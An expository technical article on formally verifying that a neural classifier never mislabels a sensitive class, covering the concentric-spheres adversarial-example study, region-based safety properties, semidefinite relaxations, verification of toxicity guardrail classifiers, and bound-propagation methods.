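# Training a neural classifier to satisfy a proven safety property on one class while staying accurate

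## The problem, and why high test accuracy does not solve it

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes. When there are two classes, the network turns each input into a single number and assigns the label by comparing that number with a cut-off. Engineers usually judge such a classifier by counting its mistakes on examples held back from training. This test is too weak when one class matters so much that the user wants a mathematical proof that the network never mislabels a member of it, including members nobody has collected. The difficulty is getting this proof while keeping the classifier accurate on the other class. A network that puts every input into the important class would never mislabel a member of that class, but it would be useless.

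In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) stated this as an optimisation problem and trained small networks that come with such a proof. They used a toy problem, two concentric spheres, that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) devised in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* to study why very accurate networks still fail.

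### Scores, thresholds and training

The networks here are feedforward ReLU networks. "Feedforward" means that numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers without looping back. An input x is a list of d numbers, and d is the dimension of the problem. Each hidden layer multiplies its incoming list by a table of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and replaces every negative result with zero. That last operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). With two hidden layers the whole computation is:

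- x₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- x₂ = ReLU(W₂x₁ + b₂)
- f(x) = W₃x₂ + b₃

The last step has no ReLU and produces a single number, the score f(x). The label changes when the score crosses a value called the threshold. With a threshold of 0, negative scores mean one class and positive scores the other. The ReLUs make f a function with many linear pieces joined along creases, so nobody can find its highest value just by looking at the weights. Without the ReLUs, the three lines would reduce to a single linear formula.

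Training chooses the weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the score fits the correct label less well. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals log(1 + e^f(x)) for an input that should score below zero. This is about 0.00005 at a score of −10 and about 10 at a score of +10. The training algorithm draws a small batch of examples, computes how their average loss changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

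The training algorithm lowers the average loss, which rare mistakes barely affect. Suppose a network gives one input in ten million a score of +10 when it should be negative. That mistake adds about a millionth to the average loss, and small improvements on ordinary inputs can easily outweigh it.

Accuracy and recall summarise the finished classifier's performance. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that it labels correctly. Recall is the share of inputs in the sensitive class that it labels correctly, and the sensitive class is the one the safety proof is meant to cover. A classifier that labels every input as sensitive has a recall of 1 and, if the two classes are equally common, an accuracy of one half.

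Engineers normally estimate both figures from a sample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that a test checks one input, whereas formal verification proves that the network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region. They have vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis in mind. A specified region of this kind contains infinitely many points, so no number of passed tests can prove a claim about all of them, though one failure disproves it.

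### When one kind of mistake is worse

The standard examples of unequal errors come from medicine. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) describe disease screening, where calling a healthy person ill may lead to unnecessary follow-up, while calling an ill person healthy may delay the diagnosis. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) adds a malignant tumour classified as benign and, outside medicine, a bank approving a fraudulent loan application.

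In computer security, the imbalance between the two kinds of error comes from an attacker. A spammer wants the filter to accept spam as ordinary mail and gains nothing when it blocks ordinary mail as spam. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) designed the method in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* for this one-sided threat. It protects a single "sensitive" class, and they tested it on malware and images.

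One could try to handle the imbalance by weighting the worse error more heavily during training, but that requires a number for how much worse it is. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) points out that some harms of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify. Statisticians therefore often limit the rate of the worse error instead. Neyman–Pearson classification does this by minimising the error rate on one class while keeping the error rate on the other at or below a chosen ceiling.

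The ceiling is statistical. In an application to data on reoffending, Rava and Gang set it at 25 per cent for both classes and let the classifier decline to decide doubtful cases. Among the cases it does decide, their procedure keeps both error rates under the ceiling with a probability that the user chooses, provided future cases resemble the calibration data within each class. This may suit the screening of a population, but it offers much less against a spammer, who does not draw messages at random, and it allows some errors by design. A proof over a region of inputs allows no errors in that region, however the inputs there arise.

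### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues wanted to study the problem on data whose every property they knew, so they used two spheres with the same centre in d-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Each sphere is only a shell, the set of points at exactly that distance from the centre. Points on the inner shell form one class and points on the outer shell form the other.

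To draw an example, we choose the radius r with a fair coin toss, draw d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution to form a vector z, and set x = r·z/‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of z. The probability density of z depends only on its length, so all directions are equally likely and x is uniform over the shell of radius r.

Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the right label, but the network is given only coordinates and labels, not this rule. Gilmer and colleagues say that their choice of 1.3 for the outer radius was arbitrary, and they did not examine in detail how the gap between the spheres affects their results. The setting provides unlimited fresh data, its difficulty can be raised by increasing d, and the correct label is always certain. A point at distance 1 from the centre is on the inner sphere, whereas people can disagree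 about whether a distorted photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

### A flawless test, then a successful attack

In their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues set d = 500 and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They trained it for a million steps, using 50 new points at each step, for a total of 50 million different examples. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. The average loss on new data was below one billionth.

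This network is perfect by any ordinary standard of testing. Gilmer and colleagues next searched for errors with a projected gradient attack. The attack starts from a random point on a sphere and computes the direction in which a small move would raise the loss fastest. It takes a short step that way, rescales the point to return it to the same sphere, and repeats up to 1,000 times. Because of the rescaling, every point visited is a legitimate member of the class, as likely to appear in the test sample as any other. Many earlier explanations, which held that such errors occur only at strange inputs that the real data would never contain, therefore do not apply here.

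The attack started from random points on the inner sphere, and the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away. The two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. So a typical inner point is much closer to an error than to any other example a tester is likely to draw.

Two-dimensional slices through the space help explain how both results can hold. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary between the labels ran almost exactly midway between the circles, as it should. When Gilmer and colleagues chose a slice through two of the worst points the attack had found, the network mislabelled the entire outer circle. Slices like that take up a vanishingly small part of a 500-dimensional space, so random sampling essentially never lands in one, but an uphill search moves directly towards one.

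The effect depended on dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training at d = 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and in dimensions below 100 the attack eventually found no errors. They counted an attack as failed if it found no error from 100 starting points, so errors may still exist, as they acknowledge. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that an attack is a search, so when it fails, the model may be sound or the search may have missed an error.

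Soletskyi and Dalrymple cite Gilmer's 2018 experiment as the reason to expect that ordinary training will leave errors inside the region they care about, but the largest network they trained has only 40 inputs. At that size Gilmer's attack found no errors, though it was run against a wider network trained on far more data. In low dimensions, then, the case for a proof rests less on known errors than on having no other way to tell whether there are any.

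### Why rare errors lie close to typical points

It would be natural to blame the network or its training for the nearby errors. Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the sphere geometry alone is enough. Let p be the accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half and less than 1. Then, whatever the model and wherever its errors lie, the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

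Φ⁻¹(p)/√d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. It is 2.3 for p = 0.99 and 5.2 for an error rate of one in ten million.

The argument starts from a 1977 theorem of Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. If the errors must cover a given share of the sphere, they are farthest on average from the sphere's other points when they form a single round cap, like the ice around a pole.

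On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, where d is large, the height of a random point above the equator follows almost exactly a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. Nearly all of the surface is therefore within a few multiples of 1/√d of the equator, whichever pole one picks. A cap that covers a share 1 − p of the surface begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. Since a typical point is near the equator, this height is also roughly the point's distance from the cap.

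In 500 dimensions, if a classifier is right on 99 per cent of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. Even at one in ten million, the limit is only about 0.23, compared with the measured 0.18. For any fixed error rate, the limit shrinks as the dimension grows, and at 99 per cent accuracy in 10,000 dimensions it is 0.023.

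Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured the error rate and the distance to the nearest error at several stages of training. The distances were always near the largest that the theorem permits for the observed error rate. A few looked slightly larger, because the attack does not always find the nearest error. The errors were therefore not unusually badly placed. On this sphere, having errors at that rate is enough to make the nearest one close.

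The evidence is mixed on how far this carries over to real data. Gilmer and colleagues showed that no equally strong rule can hold for MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. They constructed an artificial error set that contains 1 per cent of the images and lies, on average, 6.59 from an image, whereas the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate were 1.3 away. So on images, errors could be pushed farther away without reducing their number.

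Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed theoretically that classifiers that resist small perturbations can exist when each class occupies a small enough volume of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured real image classes and found them concentrated in this way, which violates the assumptions of most theorems on the inevitability of errors under small perturbations.

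Attacks nonetheless became easier at higher resolution. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool the most robust models on 90 per cent of images fell by a factor of between about 6 and more than 20. The experiments did not establish why. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that an image classifier's decision boundary stays close to a test image in dozens of independent directions at once. Zhao seems right to read the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

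### Why the target is zero

For a class that must not be mislabelled, the theorem suggests that reducing the error rate without reaching zero gives little protection. Cutting the error rate a thousandfold moves the remaining errors only a little further from a typical input, and an opponent with a search procedure can still reach them. The bound no longer applies when the error rate is exactly zero, because Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the 2018 result as holding even for an optimal classifier, which is too strong, since a classifier with no errors on the sphere has no errors for an input to be near.

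A single inner point that scores above 0 is enough for the theorem to apply. A ReLU network's score changes continuously with its input, so a small patch of the sphere around that point also scores above 0. The patch covers a positive share of the surface, however tiny, which makes the error rate positive.

A classifier can score perfectly on this data. Comparing ‖x‖ with 1.15 is enough, and Gilmer and colleagues also got a perfect score from a simpler network with squared activations, trained on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a graph that links nearby points instead, and its method makes almost no errors even on perturbed inputs. An ordinary ReLU network is hard to train to zero errors because neither its training loss nor a test on clean inputs distinguishes zero errors from extremely few.

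Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore built a requirement of zero errors on one class into the training. They took the inner sphere as the sensitive class, set the threshold at 0, and required a proof that no point within distance 1 of the centre scores above it. The network may still mislabel points on the outer sphere, but each mistake lowers its accuracy.

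## Writing the safety requirement as a threshold condition on a region

A formal property of a neural network has two parts, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of a robot steered by a network. The input condition describes every situation in which the robot is near an obstacle, and the output condition rules out the actions that would cause a collision. For a two-class classifier, the input condition is that x lies in some region X, and the output condition is that the score lies on the correct side of the threshold. Soletskyi and Dalrymple write this as

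max f(x) ≤ B, taken over all x in X

where B is the threshold. The left-hand side is the highest score anywhere in the region. If that score is at most B, so is every other score in the region, and one number therefore settles a claim about infinitely many inputs.

### From a sentence to an inequality

Turning "never mislabel this class" into this inequality requires several choices, and Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's judgement shapes any such property. In Soletskyi and Dalrymple's requirement for the spheres, X is the solid ball of radius 1 and B is 0. Negative scores mean "inner" and positive scores mean "outer".

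The threshold's value is arbitrary. Subtracting B from the network's last bias lowers every score by B, so a threshold of B on the old scores is the same as a threshold of 0 on the new ones. The same kind of shift can make any network satisfy the property on a bounded region. If the highest score in X is 2.3, subtracting 2.3 from the last bias lowers that score to 0, and the property holds. However, every outer point that used to score between 0 and 2.3 now gets the wrong label. The hard part is therefore satisfying the property with few mistakes on the other class.

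The sign convention doesn't matter either, as long as it is used consistently. Many classifiers give the sensitive class high scores, in which case the property requires the smallest score over X to be at least the threshold. Reversing the sign of every score turns one version into the other, because the smallest value of f is minus the largest value of −f.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple assign labels to negative and positive scores but not to a score of exactly 0, which their property allows inside X. A network that outputs 0 for every input therefore satisfies the property, yet it mislabels either the whole sensitive class or none of it, depending only on the label given to 0. For the guarantee to work, a score of 0 must mean "inner".

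Pfrommer and colleagues use the opposite rule. Their classifier assigns the sensitive class when g(x) + τ > 0 and the other class when g(x) + τ ≤ 0, where g(x) is the score and τ is an adjustable shift. Under that rule, the property has to be a strict inequality. Requiring a small margin, such as max f(x) ≤ −0.001, gives the right label under either rule.

### Why the condition gives a recall of exactly 1

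Assume that X contains the whole sensitive class and that a score of 0 means "sensitive". Every member of the class then has a score no higher than the highest score in X, which is at most 0. The classifier therefore labels every member correctly, so its recall is 1.

The argument depends on X containing the class. For the spheres this is true by definition, because every inner point has length 1 and the ball contains every point of length 1 or less. For toxic messages or malware, nobody can check this way that X contains the class.

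If X contains only a share c of the class, the same argument shows that recall is at least c. If X also contains a share e of the other class, the property forces the classifier to mislabel that share, so accuracy on the other class is at most 1 − e. The spheres are the ideal case, with c = 1 and e = 0.

### Filling in the sphere

The inner class is only a shell, but Soletskyi and Dalrymple require the property on the whole ball, including points that never occur in the data. This is stricter than requiring correct labels on the class.

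A one-dimensional version shows the difference. The inner class is then the two points −1 and 1, and the outer class is −1.3 and 1.3. Consider the score

f(x) = | |x| − 0.9 | − 0.2

which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. Both inner points score −0.1 and both outer points score 0.2, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But the score at the centre is 0.7, so the property fails on the filled-in region. The failure is harmless for this task, since no input is ever at the centre, and yet no sound verifier could certify the network.

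The stricter requirement excludes only some perfect classifiers. For example, the score ‖x‖ − 1.15 meets it, because its maximum over the ball is −0.15. More generally, a convex (bowl-shaped) score always reaches its maximum over a ball somewhere on the surface, so for such a score, a threshold on the whole ball is no harder to meet than the same threshold on the sphere.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple fill in the sphere to make a ball because their method works with convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The sphere is not convex, since the segment between two opposite points passes through the centre, and the ball is the smallest convex region that contains it. Their bounding method would give the same answer for the sphere as for the ball anyway, which is also why they prove nothing about the outer class.

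### Why there is no proof for the outer class

The matching requirement for the outer class would be

min f(x) ≥ 0, taken over all x with ‖x‖ = 1.3

Soletskyi and Dalrymple's paper has "max" here, which must be a slip, because the maximum is at least 0 if even one outer point scores 0 or more. They explain that they cannot enforce this condition because a semidefinite bound on a region also bounds the region's filled-in version. The bound covers both because of the constraints in their relaxation.

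For an input x, let v be the list containing 1, the entries of x, and the outputs of the two hidden layers. The matrix P = vvᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in v, including each entry with itself. The relaxation searches over a larger set of matrices. It keeps a few constraints that every true P satisfies and requires P to be positive semidefinite, which means that uᵀPu is never negative for any list of numbers u. In this larger set, the entry for x₁² can be greater than the square of the entry for x₁, although the two are equal when P comes from running the network.

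The products of inputs with each other form a d × d block of P, and this block appears in only one constraint, the one on the length of x. The block's diagonal entries are x₁², x₂² and so on, and they add up to ‖x‖². For the outer sphere, the constraint is that they add up to 1.3² = 1.69. Any point inside the sphere can be made to satisfy it:

1. Take a point x with ‖x‖ < 1.3, run the network on it and form the true matrix P.
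2. Add (1.69 − ‖x‖²)/d to each diagonal entry of the input block. The added matrix is positive semidefinite, and the sum of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite too.
3. The diagonal of the input block now adds up to 1.69, so the length constraint holds. The other constraints do not involve this block, so they still hold.
4. The relaxation calculates the score from the entries for the last hidden layer. Those have not changed, so the score is still f(x).

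At the centre of the two-dimensional problem, the input block is all zeros, and step 2 puts 0.845 in both diagonal places. Averaging the four outer points (1.3, 0), (−1.3, 0), (0, 1.3) and (0, −1.3) gives the same numbers, because their average position is the centre and the average square of each coordinate is 0.845. The relaxation's constraints allow an average of several inputs as well as a single input.

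The relaxation on the outer sphere therefore allows the score of every point inside the sphere, so any lower bound it gives holds for the whole ball of radius 1.3. A certificate that outer points score at least 0 would also certify that inner points do. Together with the property for the inner class, this would force the score to be exactly 0 throughout the inner ball. Soletskyi and Dalrymple write that the classifier would have to output zero everywhere, which is slightly too strong, since the score could still be positive outside the inner ball.

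No network can have both certificates from this relaxation, whichever label a score of 0 gets. If 0 means "inner", the proof for the outer class needs a lower bound strictly above 0, and that bound would also apply to the inner points. If 0 means "outer", the inner points must score strictly below 0, which contradicts the outer certificate.

By the same argument, the inner sphere had to be the sensitive class, because filling it in adds no outer points, while filling in the outer sphere adds the entire inner class.

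This limit comes from the relaxation, and a proof for both classes is logically possible. Gilmer and colleagues provide one for their network with squared activations. They show that its score can be written as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² − 1

where z is the input after a rotation and the α's depend on the weights. A rotation preserves length, so on the inner sphere the squares add up to 1 and the score is a weighted average of the α's, minus 1. It is never positive exactly when no α exceeds 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, and the score is never negative exactly when every α is at least 1/1.69, or about 0.592. Checking that all d numbers lie between 0.592 and 1 therefore proves the property for both classes at once (strictly between, if ties matter).

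The check also detects errors that testing on random points misses. With unlimited training data in 500 dimensions, all 500 α's ended up in the interval. With a training set of one million points, 325 α's fell outside it, although the network made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere.

One could also keep the relaxation, cut the outer sphere into pieces, and prove the bound separately for each. The filled-in version of each piece must miss the inner ball, so the piece must fit inside a cap that starts at height 1 on a sphere of radius 1.3. Such a cap covers at most a fraction 0.65^d of the sphere. At d = 40, the largest size Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained, the proof would need at least 30 million pieces.

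### One sensitive class as a problem of its own

Many applications need a proof for only one class. Pfrommer and colleagues formulate this as a general problem called asymmetric robustness certification. Besides spam, they list malware, malicious network traffic, fake news and social media bots, hate speech, insurance claims and financial fraud as cases where attackers want only false negatives, meaning members of the sensitive class that the classifier lets through. Earlier work on malware used the asymmetry, but only against attackers who add features to a file. Pfrommer and colleagues also allow attackers to change existing features.

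Their guarantee covers a separate ball around each input, whereas the threshold condition covers a fixed region X. For each input x that the classifier places in the sensitive class, they calculate a radius r(x) such that no change smaller than r(x) alters the label. An unaltered spam message that the filter accepts as ordinary mail therefore gets no certificate. The condition on X applies regardless of the classifier's initial label, so it also covers members of the class that the classifier might otherwise have misclassified even without any alteration.

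Both versions have the same trade-off. Raising the shift τ moves more inputs into the sensitive class and enlarges the certified radii there, but lowers accuracy on the other class. In the limit, the radii are infinite and the classifier is useless, so a certified radius means little without the corresponding accuracy. When Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods, they set τ so that accuracy on unaltered inputs is the same for both classes. They get their radii from a network whose score is a convex function of simple features.

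### Classes with no formula

Choosing X was easy for the inner sphere because it has a formula. No formula defines the set of toxic messages, so X is usually a region drawn around examples.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* on guardrail classifiers, which screen messages going into or out of a large language model. They trained three, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a large network (the backbone) turns a prompt into a list of d numbers, its hidden-layer representation. A small final layer (the head) calculates z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b from those numbers and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), giving a score between 0 and 1. Toxic prompts should score high, so the safety property is that every point in the region scores above the threshold.

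Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each backbone and drew a box around the resulting points. The box has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate. The lowest value of z anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The formula works because each term depends on a single coordinate, so the terms can be minimised separately. A term with positive wᵢ is smallest at the coordinate's lower limit, and a term with negative wᵢ is smallest at its upper limit. The sigmoid increases with z, so σ(z_min) is the lowest score in the box. This result is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates to compute. It is much easier than bounding a whole ReLU network because the part being checked has no hidden layers.

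Here is an example in two dimensions. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and suppose three toxic prompts have the representations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their z values are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so their scores are 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97, all above a threshold of 0.5. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second. Then

z_min = min(2, 6) + min(0, −2) − 0.5 = 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5

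and the lowest score is 0.38. The property fails even though the classifier labels all three prompts correctly. The failure is at the corner (1, 2), where there are no prompts.

Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the axes to follow the main directions in which the points spread. In the example, the three points lie on a line, so a box aligned with that line shrinks to the segment between the outermost points. This raises z_min to 1.5, and the property holds. Rotating the weights in the same way keeps every score unchanged, so the calculation is still exact.

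Every box configuration failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues tried one box around all the prompts and also several smaller boxes around clusters of them. They used two thresholds, one that balanced the two kinds of error and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts in a test set. For Llama, both thresholds were 0.80.

A failed property can mean that the classifier is bad or that the region contains points no real prompt would produce. Kezins and colleagues argue that the classifiers really do make mistakes, because some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes received very low scores, with minimums of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. This is convincing evidence of mistakes, but it makes the single-box result less informative. A box drawn around a mislabeled prompt has to fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed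 the same errors. The cause is less clear for the smaller boxes, because a failing box need not contain one of these prompts, and nobody can turn a failing point back into text to check whether a real prompt could produce it.

The Llama classifier also shows that a small test can reveal little. It correctly identified all 100 toxic prompts in the test set and had an accuracy of 98.5 per cent, but at least one of the 10,000 prompts scored 0.003, far below the threshold of 0.80.

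Kezins and colleagues tested how well the boxes matched the class by redrawing them from 9,900 toxic prompts and checking how many of 100 held-out prompts fell inside. The single Llama box captured only 23 per cent. Even if the property had held on that box, it would have guaranteed a recall of only about 23 per cent on similar prompts. The GPT-2 box captured 83 per cent. They think the Llama box captured less because the larger model's representations of toxic text are more widely dispersed.

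The number of coordinates could explain much of it. A new prompt is inside the box only if every one of its coordinates is within the range of the earlier prompts. For a single coordinate, the chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier values is 2 in 9,901. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and if they varied independently, a new prompt would be inside the box only 44 per cent of the time. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, the figure is 86 per cent, close to the measured 83. These estimates are rough because coordinates are not independent, but they suggest that a box in thousands of dimensions will miss many new examples however the model represents toxicity.

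Dividing the prompts into clusters hardly helped. The smaller Llama boxes contained at most 28 per cent of the held-back toxic prompts and were worse at excluding harmless prompts. Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the toxic prompts. At the balanced threshold, the share of the fitted distribution that scored as toxic was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. If the fitted distribution is accurate, these figures estimate how often the head is right, but they do not rule out mistakes in any region.

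### Testing a region before proving anything

The shares c and e depend on the region and the data, not on the classifier. Anyone can estimate them before starting a proof by collecting new examples of both classes and counting how many fall in the region.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured both what their regions capture and what they wrongly include. They worked with two sensitive classes of text: questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot, and questions asking for medical advice. They turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and drew boxes around the results to form regions. What they call generalisability is the share of reworded sentences from the sensitive class that land in at least one region. The embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class.

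The results for an ordinarily trained network show why the first measure matters. "Captured" is the share of reworded sentences inside the regions, and "proved" is the share of regions where the verifier could prove the property.

| Region | Robot questions: captured | Robot questions: proved | Medical questions: captured | Medical questions: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence (±0.005) | 2% | 89% | 0.1% | 98% |
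| Larger cube around each sentence (±0.05) | 38% | 0% | 28% | 5% |
| One box around the whole class, trimmed | 51% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Box around each sentence and its rewordings | 48% | 2% | 29% | 50% |

The tiny cubes had the highest share of successful proofs, but they contain almost nothing except the sentences used to draw them, so that share alone is a poor basis for choosing a region. Boxes drawn around a sentence and its rewordings did better than cubes of similar size, because they extend in the directions in which real sentences vary. Some proofs failed because the verifier was sound but not complete. With a complete verifier, the share of proved boxes in the last row rose to 12 per cent for robot questions and 62 per cent for medical ones.

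The trimming in the third row is a way to reduce e. Whenever a sentence from the other class lies inside the box, the algorithm moves one side of the box inwards just far enough to exclude it, choosing the side that loses the fewest sensitive sentences. Casadio and colleagues point out that this leaves the excluded sentence just outside the box, with almost identical points still inside. If the classifier labels the excluded sentence correctly, it will probably give those neighbours the same label, and the property then fails on the box. A region needs some space between its edge and the nearest examples of the other class, as there is between the spheres of radius 1 and 1.3.

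The embedding error was small. In the worst case, 3 of 3,400 boxes around robot questions contained a sentence from the other class, and none of the medical boxes did. One of these sentences was a reworded insult, "You a chump", which closely resembles a clumsy version of "Are you a robot?".

Casadio and colleagues drew regions only for the sensitive class, for two reasons unrelated to semidefinite bounds. Letting a dangerous question through the filter may be illegal, which is worse than the inconvenience of blocking a harmless one. The other class in their data also consists of all remaining sentences, which have no common meaning to draw a region around.

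Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, avoid estimating c by fixing in advance what a region must contain. Given a sentence and a list of synonyms for its words, they find the largest distance by which every word's representation can move while a verifier still proves that the label stays the same. If every synonym is within that distance, no combination of substitutions can change the label. A toxicity detector with a test accuracy of 95 per cent passed this check on 50 per cent of the test sentences. The guarantee covers all the listed synonyms, but not toxic sentences phrased in some other way.

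Estimates of c and e are only as reliable as the examples used to compute them. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, includes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur, and a model with few false alarms did not flag it. A held-out set of mostly obvious abuse would make a region look more complete than it is. The labels can also be doubtful. When Casadio and colleagues asked two people whether reworded sentences still belonged to their original class, both said yes for most sentences but often disagreed about which ones did not.

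## Computing a guaranteed upper bound on the classifier's output

For a fixed region X, the safety property depends only on the highest score the network produces anywhere in X. A projected gradient attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, because it finds scores the network produces at particular points in X and may miss higher ones. Proving the property requires a certified upper bound on the maximum.

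Several methods compute such bounds, and a network small enough to work through by hand shows how they differ. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The region is the unit disc, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The two neurons have inputs y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs z₁ and z₂. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the same two neurons over a square region to compare two of the methods.

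### Why the exact maximum is hard to find

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. If we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes linear and its maximum is easy to find. The example has four cases:

- With both neurons on, g = 2x₁, which reaches 2 at the point (1, 0).
- With only the first on, g = x₁ + x₂, which is at most √2, or about 1.414.
- With only the second on, g = x₁ − x₂, which is also at most √2.
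- With both off, g = 0.

The true maximum is therefore 2. This method is exact for any ReLU network, but n hidden neurons have 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The largest network that Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained has 240 hidden neurons, and so about 10⁷² patterns. Most of these patterns don't occur for any input, but the number that do can still grow exponentially with the input dimension.

A much better exact method probably doesn't exist. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a network's output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any region that contains a small open patch,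 so using a ball instead of a box doesn't avoid the hardness.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even estimating the maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Such an estimate would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is enough to decide whether the safety property holds. They also showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption, going through the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best general method, although its running time is exponential in the input dimension. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the problem stays hard when a little noise is added to the weights, so the hard networks are not just rare coincidences.

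These results are about the worst case. Someone training a classifier can choose among networks and may be able to find one whose maximum is easy to bound.

### Why an upper bound is enough

Suppose a method computes a number U that is guaranteed to be at least the true maximum. If U ≤ 0, the property holds, even if the true maximum is far lower. If U > 0, the network may be unsafe, or it may be safe and the bound too loose to prove it.

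Lowering the last bias can make any network satisfy the property on a bounded region, but it reduces accuracy on the other class. A proof requires lowering the bias by the upper bound U rather than by the true maximum, so the gap between them can cause additional mistakes on that class.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method computes a lower and upper bound on each number in the network. On the disc, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Combining these bounds puts y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and g is at most 4.

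This bound is twice the true maximum, for two reasons. First, y₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Second, z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ only when x₂ = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 on the same input. Interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each neuron without tracking how the neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deep network the error compounds, because each layer's ranges are computed from the inflated ranges of the layer before.

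Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network twice, so verifiers still use it as a preliminary step. If a neuron's input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is always on or always off, and later steps can treat it exactly. Only neurons whose range includes both signs, called unstable neurons, make an exact bound hard to compute.

### Linear bound propagation

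Linear bound propagation keeps a formula for each neuron instead of a range. For an unstable neuron whose input y lies between l and u, the graph of ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains this bent line is a triangle. Its upper side gives

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

and any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 gives a lower bound, ReLU(y) ≥ αy.

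In the example, the ranges from −2 to 2 give ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1 for each neuron. Adding the two upper bounds gives

g ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2

which is at most 3 on the disc. The result is better than 4 because x₂ cancels when the formulas are added, whereas intervals have nothing to cancel.

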